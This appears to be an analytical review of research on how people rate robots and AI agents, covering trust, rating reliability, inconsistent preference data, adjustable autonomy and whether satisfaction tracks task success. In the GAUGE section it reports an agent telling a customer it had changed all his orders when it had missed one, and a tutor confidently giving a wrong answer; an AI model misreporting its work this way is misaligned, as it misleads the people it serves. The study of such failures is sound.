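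Twenty people each guided a simulated robot to a disaster victim and back five times. They could steer it with a joypad or click on a destination and let it drive. All twenty could switch between these modes, and for ten of them the robot could switch too. During each run, the operators had to compare rotated shapes for 30 seconds, which made steering harder, and the robot's sensor became unreliable for another 30 seconds. After each run, they rated their trust in the robot, their trust in themselves and how well they and the robot understood each other.

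When only the operator could switch, people with a more internal locus of control trusted the robot less (a correlation of −.67, p = .034). Chiou and colleagues suggest that these people feel solely responsible for the outcome and so are reluctant to trust anyone else with it. The correlation was not significant when the robot could switch too. They think such a robot may seem more like a collaborator than a tool.

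This is weak evidence. With ten people, the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to about −.9. The researchers had nine measures of trust, understanding, workload and performance. If they tested all nine against locus of control in both groups, they would expect about one significant result by chance, and they found one. Trust was so uniformly high in the second group that a correlation would have been hard to detect. None of the 20 participants had a strongly external locus of control, and the study measured trust rather than satisfaction.

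Operators with a more internal locus of control didn't let the robot drive significantly less often. In the second experiment by Kalliokoski and colleagues, people who preferred each method had nearly the same average locus-of-control scores (29.4 and 30.8, p = .75). Designers shouldn't yet use this trait to decide how much autonomy an operator's robot should have.

### How people want to be driven

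People can disagree about risk in many driving situations. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* discusses a theory that drivers try to stay within a "comfort zone" that differs from person to person, for example in how much distance they keep from other cars. This might seem to imply that an automated car should drive like its owner.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator and, in a later session, rode in automated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. Overall, they preferred a style more defensive than their own, although the difference was clear in only two of the four driving tasks.

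On each task, at least 80% of participants preferred the driving style they thought was most like their own, but about half misidentified their own style. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly (.86) with that of the style they believed was theirs, but the correlation between the style they believed was theirs and their real one was only .40. Perhaps people want a car that drives the way they imagine they do, or they assume that any ride they enjoyed must resemble their own driving.

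In a study by Peng and colleagues, the 24 participants found a defensive driving style more comfortable overall than an aggressive one, but those who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire rated the aggressive style as more natural. Because "natural" meant close to their own driving, these people may have been describing how they drive, or think they drive, rather than how they want to be driven.

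Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested an automatic speed control that learned from drivers' overrides. Forty-three people used the ordinary version in a simulator and then the learning version. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, but six people were less satisfied with the learning version. Several drivers said they liked its speeds better but gave it a lower overall rating because it didn't explain its behaviour.

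Everyone used the ordinary version first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The improvement also doesn't prove that the drivers wanted different things. The ordinary version never exceeded the speed limit, and if most drivers wanted to go slightly faster, one faster setting might have pleased nearly everyone. The researchers could have checked whether preferences differed by giving some drivers a version that had learned from another driver.

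### Telling the causes apart

Suppose novices give a coding agent that explains every step an average of 4.2 stars, while experts give it 3.1. The designer should first make sure that both groups gave it similar tasks, since experts may have asked for harder work. Three further tests can help to explain the gap:

| Test | If the cause is scale use | If they read the question differently | If they want different things |
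|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups rate the same recordings of several agents | Experts are stricter about all of them | The gap is large on some questions and small on others | The gap depends on how the agent behaves |
| A random half of each group gets a more specific question | The gap stays about the same | The gap shrinks | The gap stays about the same |
| Operators choose an agent for their next task | Both groups make similar choices | Both groups make similar choices | The groups choose differently |

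The choice is probably the most useful of these, because it involves neither a rating scale nor a word like "helpful". The designer could let people try the agent and a version that explains less, without saying which is which, and then ask which they want to keep. If most experts keep the one that explains less and most novices keep the other, the company should probably offer both. If nearly everyone keeps the same one, the gap in ratings is a poor reason to build a separate agent for experts.

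The causes can also occur together. A choice between two agents won't show that an operator dislikes both, so the designer can add a third option of doing the next task without an agent. A strict rater who is satisfied should still pick one of the agents, while the rescue worker who trusts none of her robots may prefer to work without them.

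## Why one person's ratings change over time

One operator can rate the same work differently at different times. If the developer rates her original login page again and gives it three stars instead of four, her opinion may have changed, or she may have answered differently without changing her opinion. Separating these explanations requires at least three ratings from each person, enough people, and some assumptions.

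### Three ratings of the same work

Suppose many operators rate the same saved pieces of work twice, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of .80. If nobody's opinion changed, a fifth of the variation in the ratings is random error. If everybody answers with perfect reliability, there is no random error and some opinions changed. In general,

$$r_{12} = \rho \times s_{12}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the ratings, $\rho$ is their reliability and $s_{12}$ is stability, measured here as the correlation between people's underlying opinions on the two occasions. Many pairs of numbers multiply to .80.

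Heise (1969), in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation*, solved this by adding a third occasion. The first and third ratings are still only two answers, so unreliability lowers their correlation once. But opinions have had two intervals in which to change:

$$r_{13} = \rho \times s_{12} \times s_{23}$$

Combining the three correlations gives

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}} \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{23}} \qquad s_{23} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{12}}$$

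If opinions never change, all three correlations equal the reliability. If opinions drift, the correlation between the first and third ratings is lower than the other two.

Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) applied the method in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. They had 118 people rate 100 film titles on three occasions. The correlation was 0.8986 between the first and second occasions, 0.9028 between the second and third, and 0.8783 between the first and third. Therefore:

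$$\rho = \frac{0.8986 \times 0.9028}{0.8783} = 0.924 \qquad s_{12} = \frac{0.8783}{0.9028} = 0.973 \qquad s_{23} = \frac{0.8783}{0.8986} = 0.977$$

About 92% of the variation in the ratings came from differences in opinion and 8% from random error. Opinions hardly changed. The first correlation is about .10 below a perfect 1, and random error accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap.

People rated films they loved or hated more consistently than films they found middling. This may be partly because someone with a strong opinion can waver a little and still choose five stars, while someone undecided between two and three will switch easily. People who clicked faster were no less consistent.

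These are film ratings, and people may rate agents less consistently. Many people formed their opinion of a famous film years ago, while an operator often rates work she has just seen. The 100 films also probably differed more in appeal than a few decent agents would. If opinions of an agent's work had a tenth of the variance of opinions of the films, with the same random error, reliability would fall from 0.92 to 0.55.

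The method assumes that ratings are equally reliable on all three occasions and that their errors are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, this inflates the reliability estimate. The method also assumes that opinions don't change and then change back, as they might if a bad week at work affected only the second occasion. Sometimes the results reveal a problem, as when correlations of .60, .60 and .70 give an impossible stability of 1.17.

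A correlation also can't detect a change that affects everyone equally, so researchers need to compare the average ratings as well.

### How inconsistency limits prediction

Because a model can't predict the random error in a person's ratings, the correlation between its predictions and those ratings can be at most the square root of the ratings' reliability, even if it predicts the person's opinion perfectly. For the film ratings, that limit is √0.924, or about 0.96.

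An ideal model that knew a person's exact opinion would predict her next rating better than her own earlier rating does, because the earlier rating contains random error too. Amatriain and colleagues found that two ratings of the same film by the same person typically differed by 0.557 to 0.816 stars, depending on which ratings they compared. (These are root-mean-square differences, which give large differences extra weight.) If opinions stayed the same, each difference contains two independent errors. The ideal model's prediction error would contain only one, so the lowest error a model could reach would be smaller by a factor of √2, at about 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

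The limit that inconsistent ratings place on a model's accuracy matters less when the model is far below it. PULSE's predictions of OpenHands ratings correlated with the real ones at only 0.29. Inconsistency alone would explain this only if the ratings' reliability were about 0.08. Users may well be inconsistent, but the model probably also failed to capture much of what they thought.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

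The three-occasion method assumes that each person has an opinion to measure. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have no such opinion when they give the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. It draws on survey research by Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were barely related to their answers to the same questions at another time. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

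Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to chatbots and score the replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical reply, from the same model to the same message, scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four types:

| Type | What it means | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
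| Non-attitude | She has no preference but answers anyway | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | She forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | She misunderstands the task or doesn't read carefully | A reply that just repeats the question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
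| Genuine preference | She has a real view, though it may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The person might have given the reply about Kanye West's suitability different scores because she saw it as balanced one day and evasive the next. Both are reasonable ways to judge it, so the scores contain some information about what she values. Ghafouri and colleagues think the scores for the greeting contain no such information.

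Ghafouri and colleagues' figure of 57% for ratings with no opinion behind them applies only to the 44 cases they selected for their inconsistent scores. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common these non-attitudes are among consistent ratings. Their classifications also depended on judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They counted all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but they had based that decision partly on the type of content.

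The greeting may also have been a slightly different experience each time. In PRISM, up to four models reply to a person's opening message, and the person scores the replies together. An ordinary greeting might get 100 beside three worse replies and 50 beside a better one. Later in a conversation, identical replies can follow different earlier messages. Four of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples include a score of exactly 50, which some people may have used to indicate that they had no view.

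It is unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. In the main text, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In an appendix, the figure is 24,138 of 43,933 (54.9%), at what appears to be the same similarity threshold. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, and in the other 71, a careful rater may have been right to give different scores.

### Harm ratings that change with the wording

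In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's ratings of seven pairs of similar requests. They judged that three of the pairs differed only in wording. In 16.7% of comparisons within those three pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

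Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to wording, but the average ratings suggest that wording isn't the whole explanation. For two differently worded questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3). If one wording had sounded worse to most people, the averages should have differed. The averages for the reactor requests did differ (79.6 and 64.7), perhaps because of the wording, or perhaps because people thought that a plan to "maximize reactor power output" was a milder request. Without exact repeats of a request, nobody can tell how much of the inconsistency would have occurred even with identical wording.

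In the other four pairs, one request was supposed to be more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of comparisons, the rater scored the supposedly milder request as more harmful by over 15 points. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. A single researcher had decided which request was worse, so some of these raters may just have disagreed.

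Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency affects the final verdict by giving each person an *inconsistency ratio*, which compares how much their ratings vary among requests on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary among randomly chosen requests. The more consistent people, whose ratios were below the median, rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't neutral noise, because less consistent people tend to judge more permissively.

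However, the ratio may make people look inconsistent because they draw distinctions. Suppose one person rates every request about pupils' records as very harmful. Another sees no harm in asking how a school stores grades, but a lot in asking for a child's personal details. The second person's ratings vary more within the theme, so she looks less consistent, even if she would give the same answers next week. Permissive people may have high ratios because they object only to the worst requests on each theme.

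Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly picked five raters per request and took a majority vote on whether the request was harmful. They report that excluding the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests, but this figure seems to be the sum of two separate results. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms (11.3%) flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 (7.3%) flipped when only the less consistent half did. Excluding the less consistent raters therefore seems to have flipped about 11% of verdicts.

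Some verdicts would probably have flipped no matter which half Ghafouri and colleagues had excluded, because PluriHarms was designed to include requests on which people disagree. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 flips were due to consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering or weighting ratings by consistency would improve a reward model.

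### Objections to the four types

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections, including that four types are unnecessary because statisticians already have models that allow for different amounts of error from each person and each item. They reply that each type needs a different remedy. A company should discard a non-attitude, interpret a constructed preference with caution, and fix the questions or screen the raters that produced an artifact. This is a good reason to distinguish the types, but it only helps if someone can tell them apart, and Ghafouri and colleagues admit that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce identical ratings.

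Another objection is that errors average out when enough people rate the same thing. The paper is right that, in principle, averaging doesn't remove errors that depend on wording or lean in one direction. But its main evidence that errors lean in one direction is the link between the inconsistency ratio and permissive ratings, and that link has another explanation.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with content and wording. Age, politics, education and other traits also predicted very little of it, so a company couldn't easily screen out inconsistent people in advance. Inattention could still be a cause, since someone can pass a check and lose concentration ten minutes later, and people probably concentrate less on greetings than on questions about slavery.

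They respond to the objection that the checks would cost too much by saying that even a few repeated items would help. They accept that human ratings may become less important if companies train models on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, but expect people's judgements to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They also agree that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other datasets or how much it affects finished models.

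### How often people repeat their answers

A planned retest avoids the selection problem in the 44 cases, because researchers choose what to repeat without knowing whether the answers will match. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two chatbot replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply drew on personal information about them. Because the questions were their own, the participants were more like operators than most annotators are.

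Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same reply in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The paper therefore trained and tested its model only on the strong preferences.

On the retest, people repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences and 17 of 29 slight ones. Strong preferences may be more repeatable, which would fit the film ratings, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p is about .17, even if all the comparisons were independent). The slight preferences were still somewhat informative, since people picked the same reply 59% of the time. They would have done so only about 41% of the time if they had answered at random and chosen "about the same" as often as in the main comparisons (18%).

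The trained model predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. This might suggest that the model had almost no room to improve. However, as with the film ratings, people's agreement with themselves isn't a ceiling. Suppose that on every comparison a person picks her usual favourite with probability $p$ and the other reply otherwise. She makes the same choice twice with probability

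$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is .739 when $p$ is about .85. A model that always predicted her usual favourite would be right 85% of the time. If she is completely settled on some comparisons and picks at random on the rest, the best possible accuracy is only 74%. The ceiling is therefore somewhere between 74% and 85%, and a retest with only 46 strong preferences leaves even those figures uncertain.

People looked much more consistent in an experiment in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight people rated pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on how similar they were overall, in meaning and in form. Each of these three kinds of rating included 24 repeats, with the two replies in the opposite order. All 72 repeats were within one point of the original rating, and 53 matched it exactly.

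Similarity may be easier to judge than satisfaction because it doesn't depend on what the rater needs. The two studies also measure consistency differently. If a rater moves one point on a five-point scale, from "slightly better" to "about the same", *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would count this as a failure to repeat her choice, but Qiu and colleagues would count her as consistent.

People who repeat their own answers can still disagree with each other. When people rated how similar two replies were in meaning, 19 of the 24 repeat ratings matched exactly, but Krippendorff's alpha between different people was only .33. They apparently had fairly settled but differing ideas of what made two replies similar.

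### Order and memory

A rating can depend on what the operator saw just before. The developer may find the login page disappointing if she has just seen an excellent page from another agent, or be relieved that it works at all if the previous page was broken. Amatriain and colleagues found that people rated films more consistently when films with similar ratings appeared together, perhaps because the standard of comparison changed less. Raters may also favour whichever reply is on the left or comes first, so Qiu and colleagues reversed the order of their repeats.

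Researchers can often cancel an order effect by varying the order. Suppose operators give an extra 0.3 stars to whichever agent they use second, because by then they have practised. If everyone uses agent B second, B gets a 0.3-star advantage. If a random half uses A second, each agent gets the advantage equally often and it disappears from the comparison.

Varying the order in which people use two agents helps less when one agent affects the other's ratings more than the reverse. For example, using an excellent agent first may make a mediocre one look terrible, while using the mediocre one first barely changes how people rate the excellent one. Researchers can then limit the comparison to the ratings each person gave the first agent they used, although this discards half the data.

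Memory can also distort a rating. According to the *peak–end rule*, people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its ending, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial repeated those 60 seconds, then added 30 more in which the water became slightly warmer but still hurt. When asked which trial to repeat, most people chose the longer one, though it contained more pain.

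Suppose an operator would rate six ten-minute stretches of work with an agent 4, 4, 1, 4, 4 and 4. The average is 3.5. The average of the worst and last stretches is 2.5, or 1 if the bad stretch comes last. Her remembered satisfaction could therefore differ a lot between two sessions with the same average. It could also change as she forgets the ordinary stretches, so that the bad one affects her rating more next week than it would today.

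Holding a hand in cold water, as participants did in a study of the peak–end rule, is very different from supervising software. An operator can look at the finished work as well as remember how the experience felt, so the rule probably affects answers about the experience more than answers about the code.

### Learning and changing expectations

Some of the best direct evidence that operators' preferences change comes from *exoskeletons*, wearable robotic devices that help people move. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) studied people walking with one on each ankle. The wearers chose their own settings by touching a blank grid on a screen. One direction on the grid changed how strongly the device helped, and the other changed when it helped. Nobody told the wearers this, so they had to choose by feel.

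First-time exoskeleton users took about one minute and 45 seconds on average to find the settings they liked best, according to University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022). The researchers were surprised by how precisely users could identify their preferred settings. But as these users gained experience, they came to prefer more assistance. Experienced exoskeleton users preferred much more assistance than first-time users did.

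This is an example of people giving fairly reliable answers about a preference that isn't stable. If the device's strength had stayed fixed, a user might have found it just right at first and too weak later. Her rating would have dropped even though neither the device nor her care in answering had changed.

The change within first-time users is stronger evidence than the difference between them and experienced users, because people who like strong assistance may be more likely to keep using exoskeletons and become experienced users. Ingraham and colleagues also measured preferred settings rather than satisfaction. Comfort scores seem to be harder to repeat than preferred settings. When wearers mark their comfort on a line, two marks for the same setting can be far apart, especially if the settings come in a random order.

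Operators of software agents presumably learn too. After a month with an agent, a developer may write clearer instructions, get better work and give higher ratings. She may also notice faults she missed at first. Anthropic reported that, compared with new users, experienced users of Claude Code more often let it run without approving each action, but this doesn't show whether they became more satisfied. Few studies seem to have asked the same operators to rate the same agent's work over several months.

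Expectations can push ratings the other way. Suppose the agent's work always deserves a 4, but the developer at first expects a 2, and after each task her expectation moves halfway towards 4. Her expectations are then 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and the work exceeds them by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If her satisfaction depends partly on how far the work exceeds her expectations, her ratings will fall even though the quality of the work hasn't changed.

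The fall in her rating reflects a real drop in satisfaction, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent had got worse. If most operators' expectations rise together, correlations between ratings on different occasions may stay high while the average rating drops.

### Repeats, ties and later ratings

The simplest way to check whether a person's ratings are consistent is to have them rate some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people are less likely to remember their answers. In their example, a company that pays 50 cents each for 10,000 ratings would spend another $250 on 500 repeats. The repeated items should be selected at random, since repeating only those with surprising ratings would exaggerate inconsistency.

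They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person to measure her consistency. That is enough to spot somebody who answers at random, but not to rank careful people. If a person would repeat her choice 75% of the time in the long run, her rate over 20 repeats could easily be anywhere from 55% to 95%. Excluding everyone below some threshold would therefore remove many people who were just unlucky.

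An operator won't rate hundreds of tasks in an afternoon, but a company could save one or two pieces of the agent's work and ask her to rate them again later. To separate reliability from stability, the company would need many operators to each rate the same work on three occasions. With only 30 operators, a correlation of .80 has a 95% confidence interval of about .62 to .90, and the formula for reliability combines three such correlations.

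A "no preference" option lets people without an opinion answer truthfully. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people answered "about the same" in 148 of 821 comparisons. If they had been forced to pick a reply, many of those answers would presumably have been close to random, and the dataset would have recorded them as preferences. However, some people will use the option to avoid thinking about a difficult comparison. It also doesn't distinguish someone who finds two replies equally good from someone who can't judge either, so a separate "I can't tell" option may be useful.

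Collecting ratings at several times can reveal changes that a single rating would miss. A rating just after a task captures the experience before the operator forgets most of it. A rating after a week of using the code can reflect bugs she hadn't found earlier, or regret at having followed the agent's advice. These ratings measure different things, so a company shouldn't average them without first deciding which one it wants to know.

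The company could ask the developer to rate each new page and, once a month, to rate the original login page again. If her ratings of both fall together, her expectations have probably risen. If she keeps giving the login page four stars but gives the new pages two, the company should look at the new pages.

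## Satisfaction compared with task performance

Even a rating that an operator would repeat a month later doesn't show that the agent did its job well. She may accept poor performance because she cares more about something else, such as staying in control, or she may not know that the performance was poor. The rating looks the same in both cases, but learning how the agent performed would change her mind only in the second.

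### A robot arm that took less effort

The earlier example of a robot arm that took less effort without making people more satisfied comes from a small study at the University of Central Florida (UCF). For *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues recruited ten people who had lived with a spinal cord injury for an average of almost 17 years. Most couldn't pick up any of the study's six household objects without help. Each participant used the arm, called UCF-MANUS, for one to two hours a week over three weeks.

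The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. The manual group steered the gripper with separate commands for each direction and rotation. The autonomous group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm reached for it and grasped it.

At the end, a therapist gave everyone a version of the Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale, which measures how a device affects a person's competence, adaptability and self-esteem. Scores run from −3 (the worst effect) to +3 (the best).

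| Average score | Autonomous | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.18 |
| Adaptability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Overall | 2.00 | 2.19 |

The autonomous group needed far fewer clicks, but its speed advantage is less clear. The original paper describes autonomous control as faster, while *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports similar times at the end of the study. The manual group seems to have caught up through practice, according to *Clinical Activities* from the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF. The two groups took about the same time to fetch objects from a countertop, but the autonomous group was faster with objects near the floor.

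In interviews, people said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge during manual operation. Kim and colleagues also found that needing more clicks was strongly linked to lower scores in the autonomous group (a correlation of −.90) but only weakly in the manual group (−.30). They conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance better than an autonomous system's. According to slides from UCF, the autonomous arm also wasn't as fast and convenient as its users had expected.

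These explanations are plausible, but ten people are too few to confirm them. Assuming five people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall scores runs from about 0.6 points in favour of autonomous control to 1.0 in favour of manual control. The study therefore shows only that a large drop in effort didn't clearly raise satisfaction, not that people prefer manual control. The difference between the two correlations could also easily be due to chance (p ≈ .25).

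The questionnaire may have favoured manual control too. People who steer the arm themselves do more of the work, so they have more reason to feel competent afterwards. Each person used only one kind of control, so nobody could compare the two. Being able to fetch a cup at all may have mattered more to them than how many clicks it took.

### Sense of agency

The *sense of agency* is psychologists' term for the experience of controlling events through one's own actions. According to one theory, the comparator model, people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and feel less in control when the two don't match.

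*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* tested how assistance affects this feeling. Twenty-four people used a joystick to move a robot arm towards objects, while the robot added its own commands:

$$a_{\text{output}} = \alpha\, a_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{user}}$$

Here $a_{\text{user}}$ is the person's command, $a_{\text{robot}}$ is the robot's, and $\alpha$ is the amount of help, from 0 (none) to 1 (the robot sets the direction). The person always controlled the speed, and the arm stopped if she let go of the joystick.

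Suppose a user pushes forward while the robot steers left at the same speed. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the arm moves at 45 degrees to her command. At 0.75, the angle is about 72 degrees. But if she is already steering towards the object, the arm follows her command regardless of how much help she gets. Trials with larger angles tended to get lower agency scores, so help may only slightly reduce the feeling of control when the robot has correctly predicted the person's goal.

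In the first part of the study, the researchers set the amount of help without telling participants what it was. As help increased, people agreed less with statements like "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". The arm also took shorter paths, and agency scores correlated with path length at .52. The amount of help affected both, so the correlation doesn't show that feeling in control made people steer badly. In some trials with a lot of help, the arm took a nearly ideal path and the person still gave an agency score above the neutral point.

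### Letting people choose the amount of help

If people differ in how much control they want, an obvious response is *adjustable autonomy*, which lets the operator or the system change how much the robot does. In the second part of the study, participants set the amount of help with a dial that started at 0.5. Each person completed eight trials, 192 in all.

The average setting was at or close to 0.5 in 54% of trials. In 20% of trials it was around 1, and in only 5% it was 0. People left the dial alone in two thirds of trials and made a noticeable change in only 16%.

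Perhaps most people wanted the robot to do about half the work. They may also have accepted the dial's starting value, or found it too much trouble to think about the dial while steering an arm. The paper acknowledges both possibilities. Starting the dial at a random value for each person would help to distinguish these explanations, since people who wanted half the help should have moved it towards the middle.

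Participants chose nearly full help about four times as often as no help, although they felt less agency with full help, so they evidently wanted something besides control. However, the 39 or so trials with nearly full help could have come from as few as five people. The participants were also members of the public rather than people who need an assistive robot. The study measured agency and choices but not satisfaction.

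In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) studied ten people with limited mobility, who might use such a robot. A robotic arm fed them pieces of fruit. In the least autonomous version, participants chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, when it should approach and at what angle it should enter the mouth. In each of the other versions, the robot made one of these three decisions.

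People had no clear preference for the extra autonomy. The differences between versions weren't statistically significant, but with ten participants, this is weak evidence that people didn't care. The test also favoured the least autonomous version, because the researchers set up the robot so that whatever people chose would work, but made the more autonomous versions fail on purpose in half of their trials. Even the least autonomous version did most of the task itself. One participant, who had a robot arm without any autonomy, said that picking up a piece of fruit and eating it took him about 45 minutes, while trials in the study averaged a minute and a half.

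The participants' comments suggest that no single setting would have satisfied everyone. One wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except the speed. Another liked the autonomous mode but wanted the robot to ask him what to do after a failure. People with more severe limitations gave higher ratings on the questions about control, effort and daily use. On average, participants said they would tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to deliver it to the mouth about 25% of the time.

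People sometimes rate the most autonomous version of an agent highest even when it succeeds less often. PsyPost's *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* reports that participants in one study found full automation the most usable and least demanding option, although they felt less in control. The fully automated robot completed 66.7% of tasks, compared with 80% when participants shared the work with it.

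Adjustable autonomy also has drawbacks. The operator has to learn what each setting does, notice when she needs a different one and interrupt her work to change it. If the robot changes the setting instead, she may lose track of what is going on, as operators did in the simulated office. A robot that asked for help only after a failure, as the man eating fruit suggested, would interrupt people less, but this works only if the robot can tell that it has failed.

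Letting people choose how much autonomy a robot has also makes its ratings harder to interpret. Suppose that people who use full autonomy give a robot 4.5 stars and people who steer it themselves give it 3.8. Full autonomy may be better, or the people who chose it may have had easier tasks. To find out, a company would have to assign some people to each setting at random, at least for a while.

### Satisfied customers whose tasks failed

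Someone who prefers to steer a robot arm usually knows that doing so takes more effort, but a customer may wrongly believe that an agent has changed her order. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested how well satisfaction tracks success when the rater can't see the result.

Language models played customers of an online shop and an airline, with personalities ranging from cooperative to rude, and other models served them as agents. A mostly automatic check then compared what each agent had done with what the task required, for example by using the shop's database.

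Three people independently read 150 of the conversations and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .79. But their ratings were no guide to whether the agent had succeeded:

| Panel's average rating | Failed | Succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher ("satisfied") | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |

Of all 150 conversations, 57.3% failed, so knowing that the panel was satisfied would not have helped predict the outcome. The panel's ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better as predictors. Because the panel was satisfied with only 40 conversations, the true failure rate among such conversations could be from about 42% to 72%, so a moderate link between satisfaction and success remains possible.

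In one conversation, a customer asked the shop to change all his pending T-shirt orders to the same purple shirt. The agent told him it had made the changes, and he left satisfied. The panel rated the conversation 5.5. But the agent had missed one of the orders, and nobody could have discovered this from the messages.

The panel's ratings were reliable but not a valid measure of task success. The three raters agreed on how pleasant the service seemed, but without access to the database, they could all miss the same failure.

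Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that satisfaction carries "essentially no information about task success". That is too broad, because they had told the panel to "rate the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" and warned that an agent could feel great without solving the problem. The ratings may well be valid measures of that feeling, but a real customer might give a lower rating once the wrong shirt arrived.

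The panel's conversations came from 12 versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers had deliberately impaired four of them. They also chose the conversations to cover different groups rather than to match the mix a real shop would get, so 57% is not an estimate of how often customer-service agents fail.

The panel did notice that something was wrong with the crippled versions, which had an average rating of 3.35, compared with 4.17 for the others, when each version was weighted equally. But one crippled version, which had to stop after six steps and never completed a task in the full test, averaged 4.64, higher than any of the three versions that the researchers had classed as good. Its messages were presumably still polite and sensible until they stopped.

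### Results by domain and by agent

In a larger test with 25 agents, a language model played an ordinary shopper and rated how the conversation felt, without seeing the task or the agent's actions. Among the conversations it rated as satisfying, the agent failed the task in 24.1% of those with the shop and 62.1% of those with the airline. People rated a separate set of maths tutoring sessions, and 38.7% of those they gave at least 8 out of 10 contained a wrong answer. One student gave full marks to a tutor who had confidently answered 165 when the correct answer was 330.

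The airline tasks may have failed more often than the shop tasks, so these figures don't show that satisfaction is a worse guide to task performance for airlines. A fair comparison would set each figure beside the overall failure rate for the same kind of task, as in the panel's results.

Another language model judged the conversations with more evidence. It could see the task and everything the agent had done, and it was instructed to consider whether the agent had followed the rules and solved the problem. Of the conversations it approved of, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. Its average scores ranked the 25 agents in almost the same order as the automatic check did, with a rank correlation of .94.

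Bodhwani and colleagues credit the judge's access to evidence for this success. But the judge also had different instructions, so the test can't separate the effects of seeing what the agent did and being told to look for success. They could have separated these effects by giving the simulated shopper the same evidence and again asking only how the conversation felt. The judge did less well in the panel's sample, where 30 of the 63 conversations it approved of (47.6%) had failed.

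Satisfaction scores were more useful for ranking agents than for judging single conversations. The simulated shopper's 25 average satisfaction scores have a rank correlation of about .84 with the agents' success rates. Averaging over many conversations removes much of the random error, and agents that succeed more often may also write clearer messages. A company comparing a very weak agent with a very strong one might therefore pick the better one from satisfaction alone.

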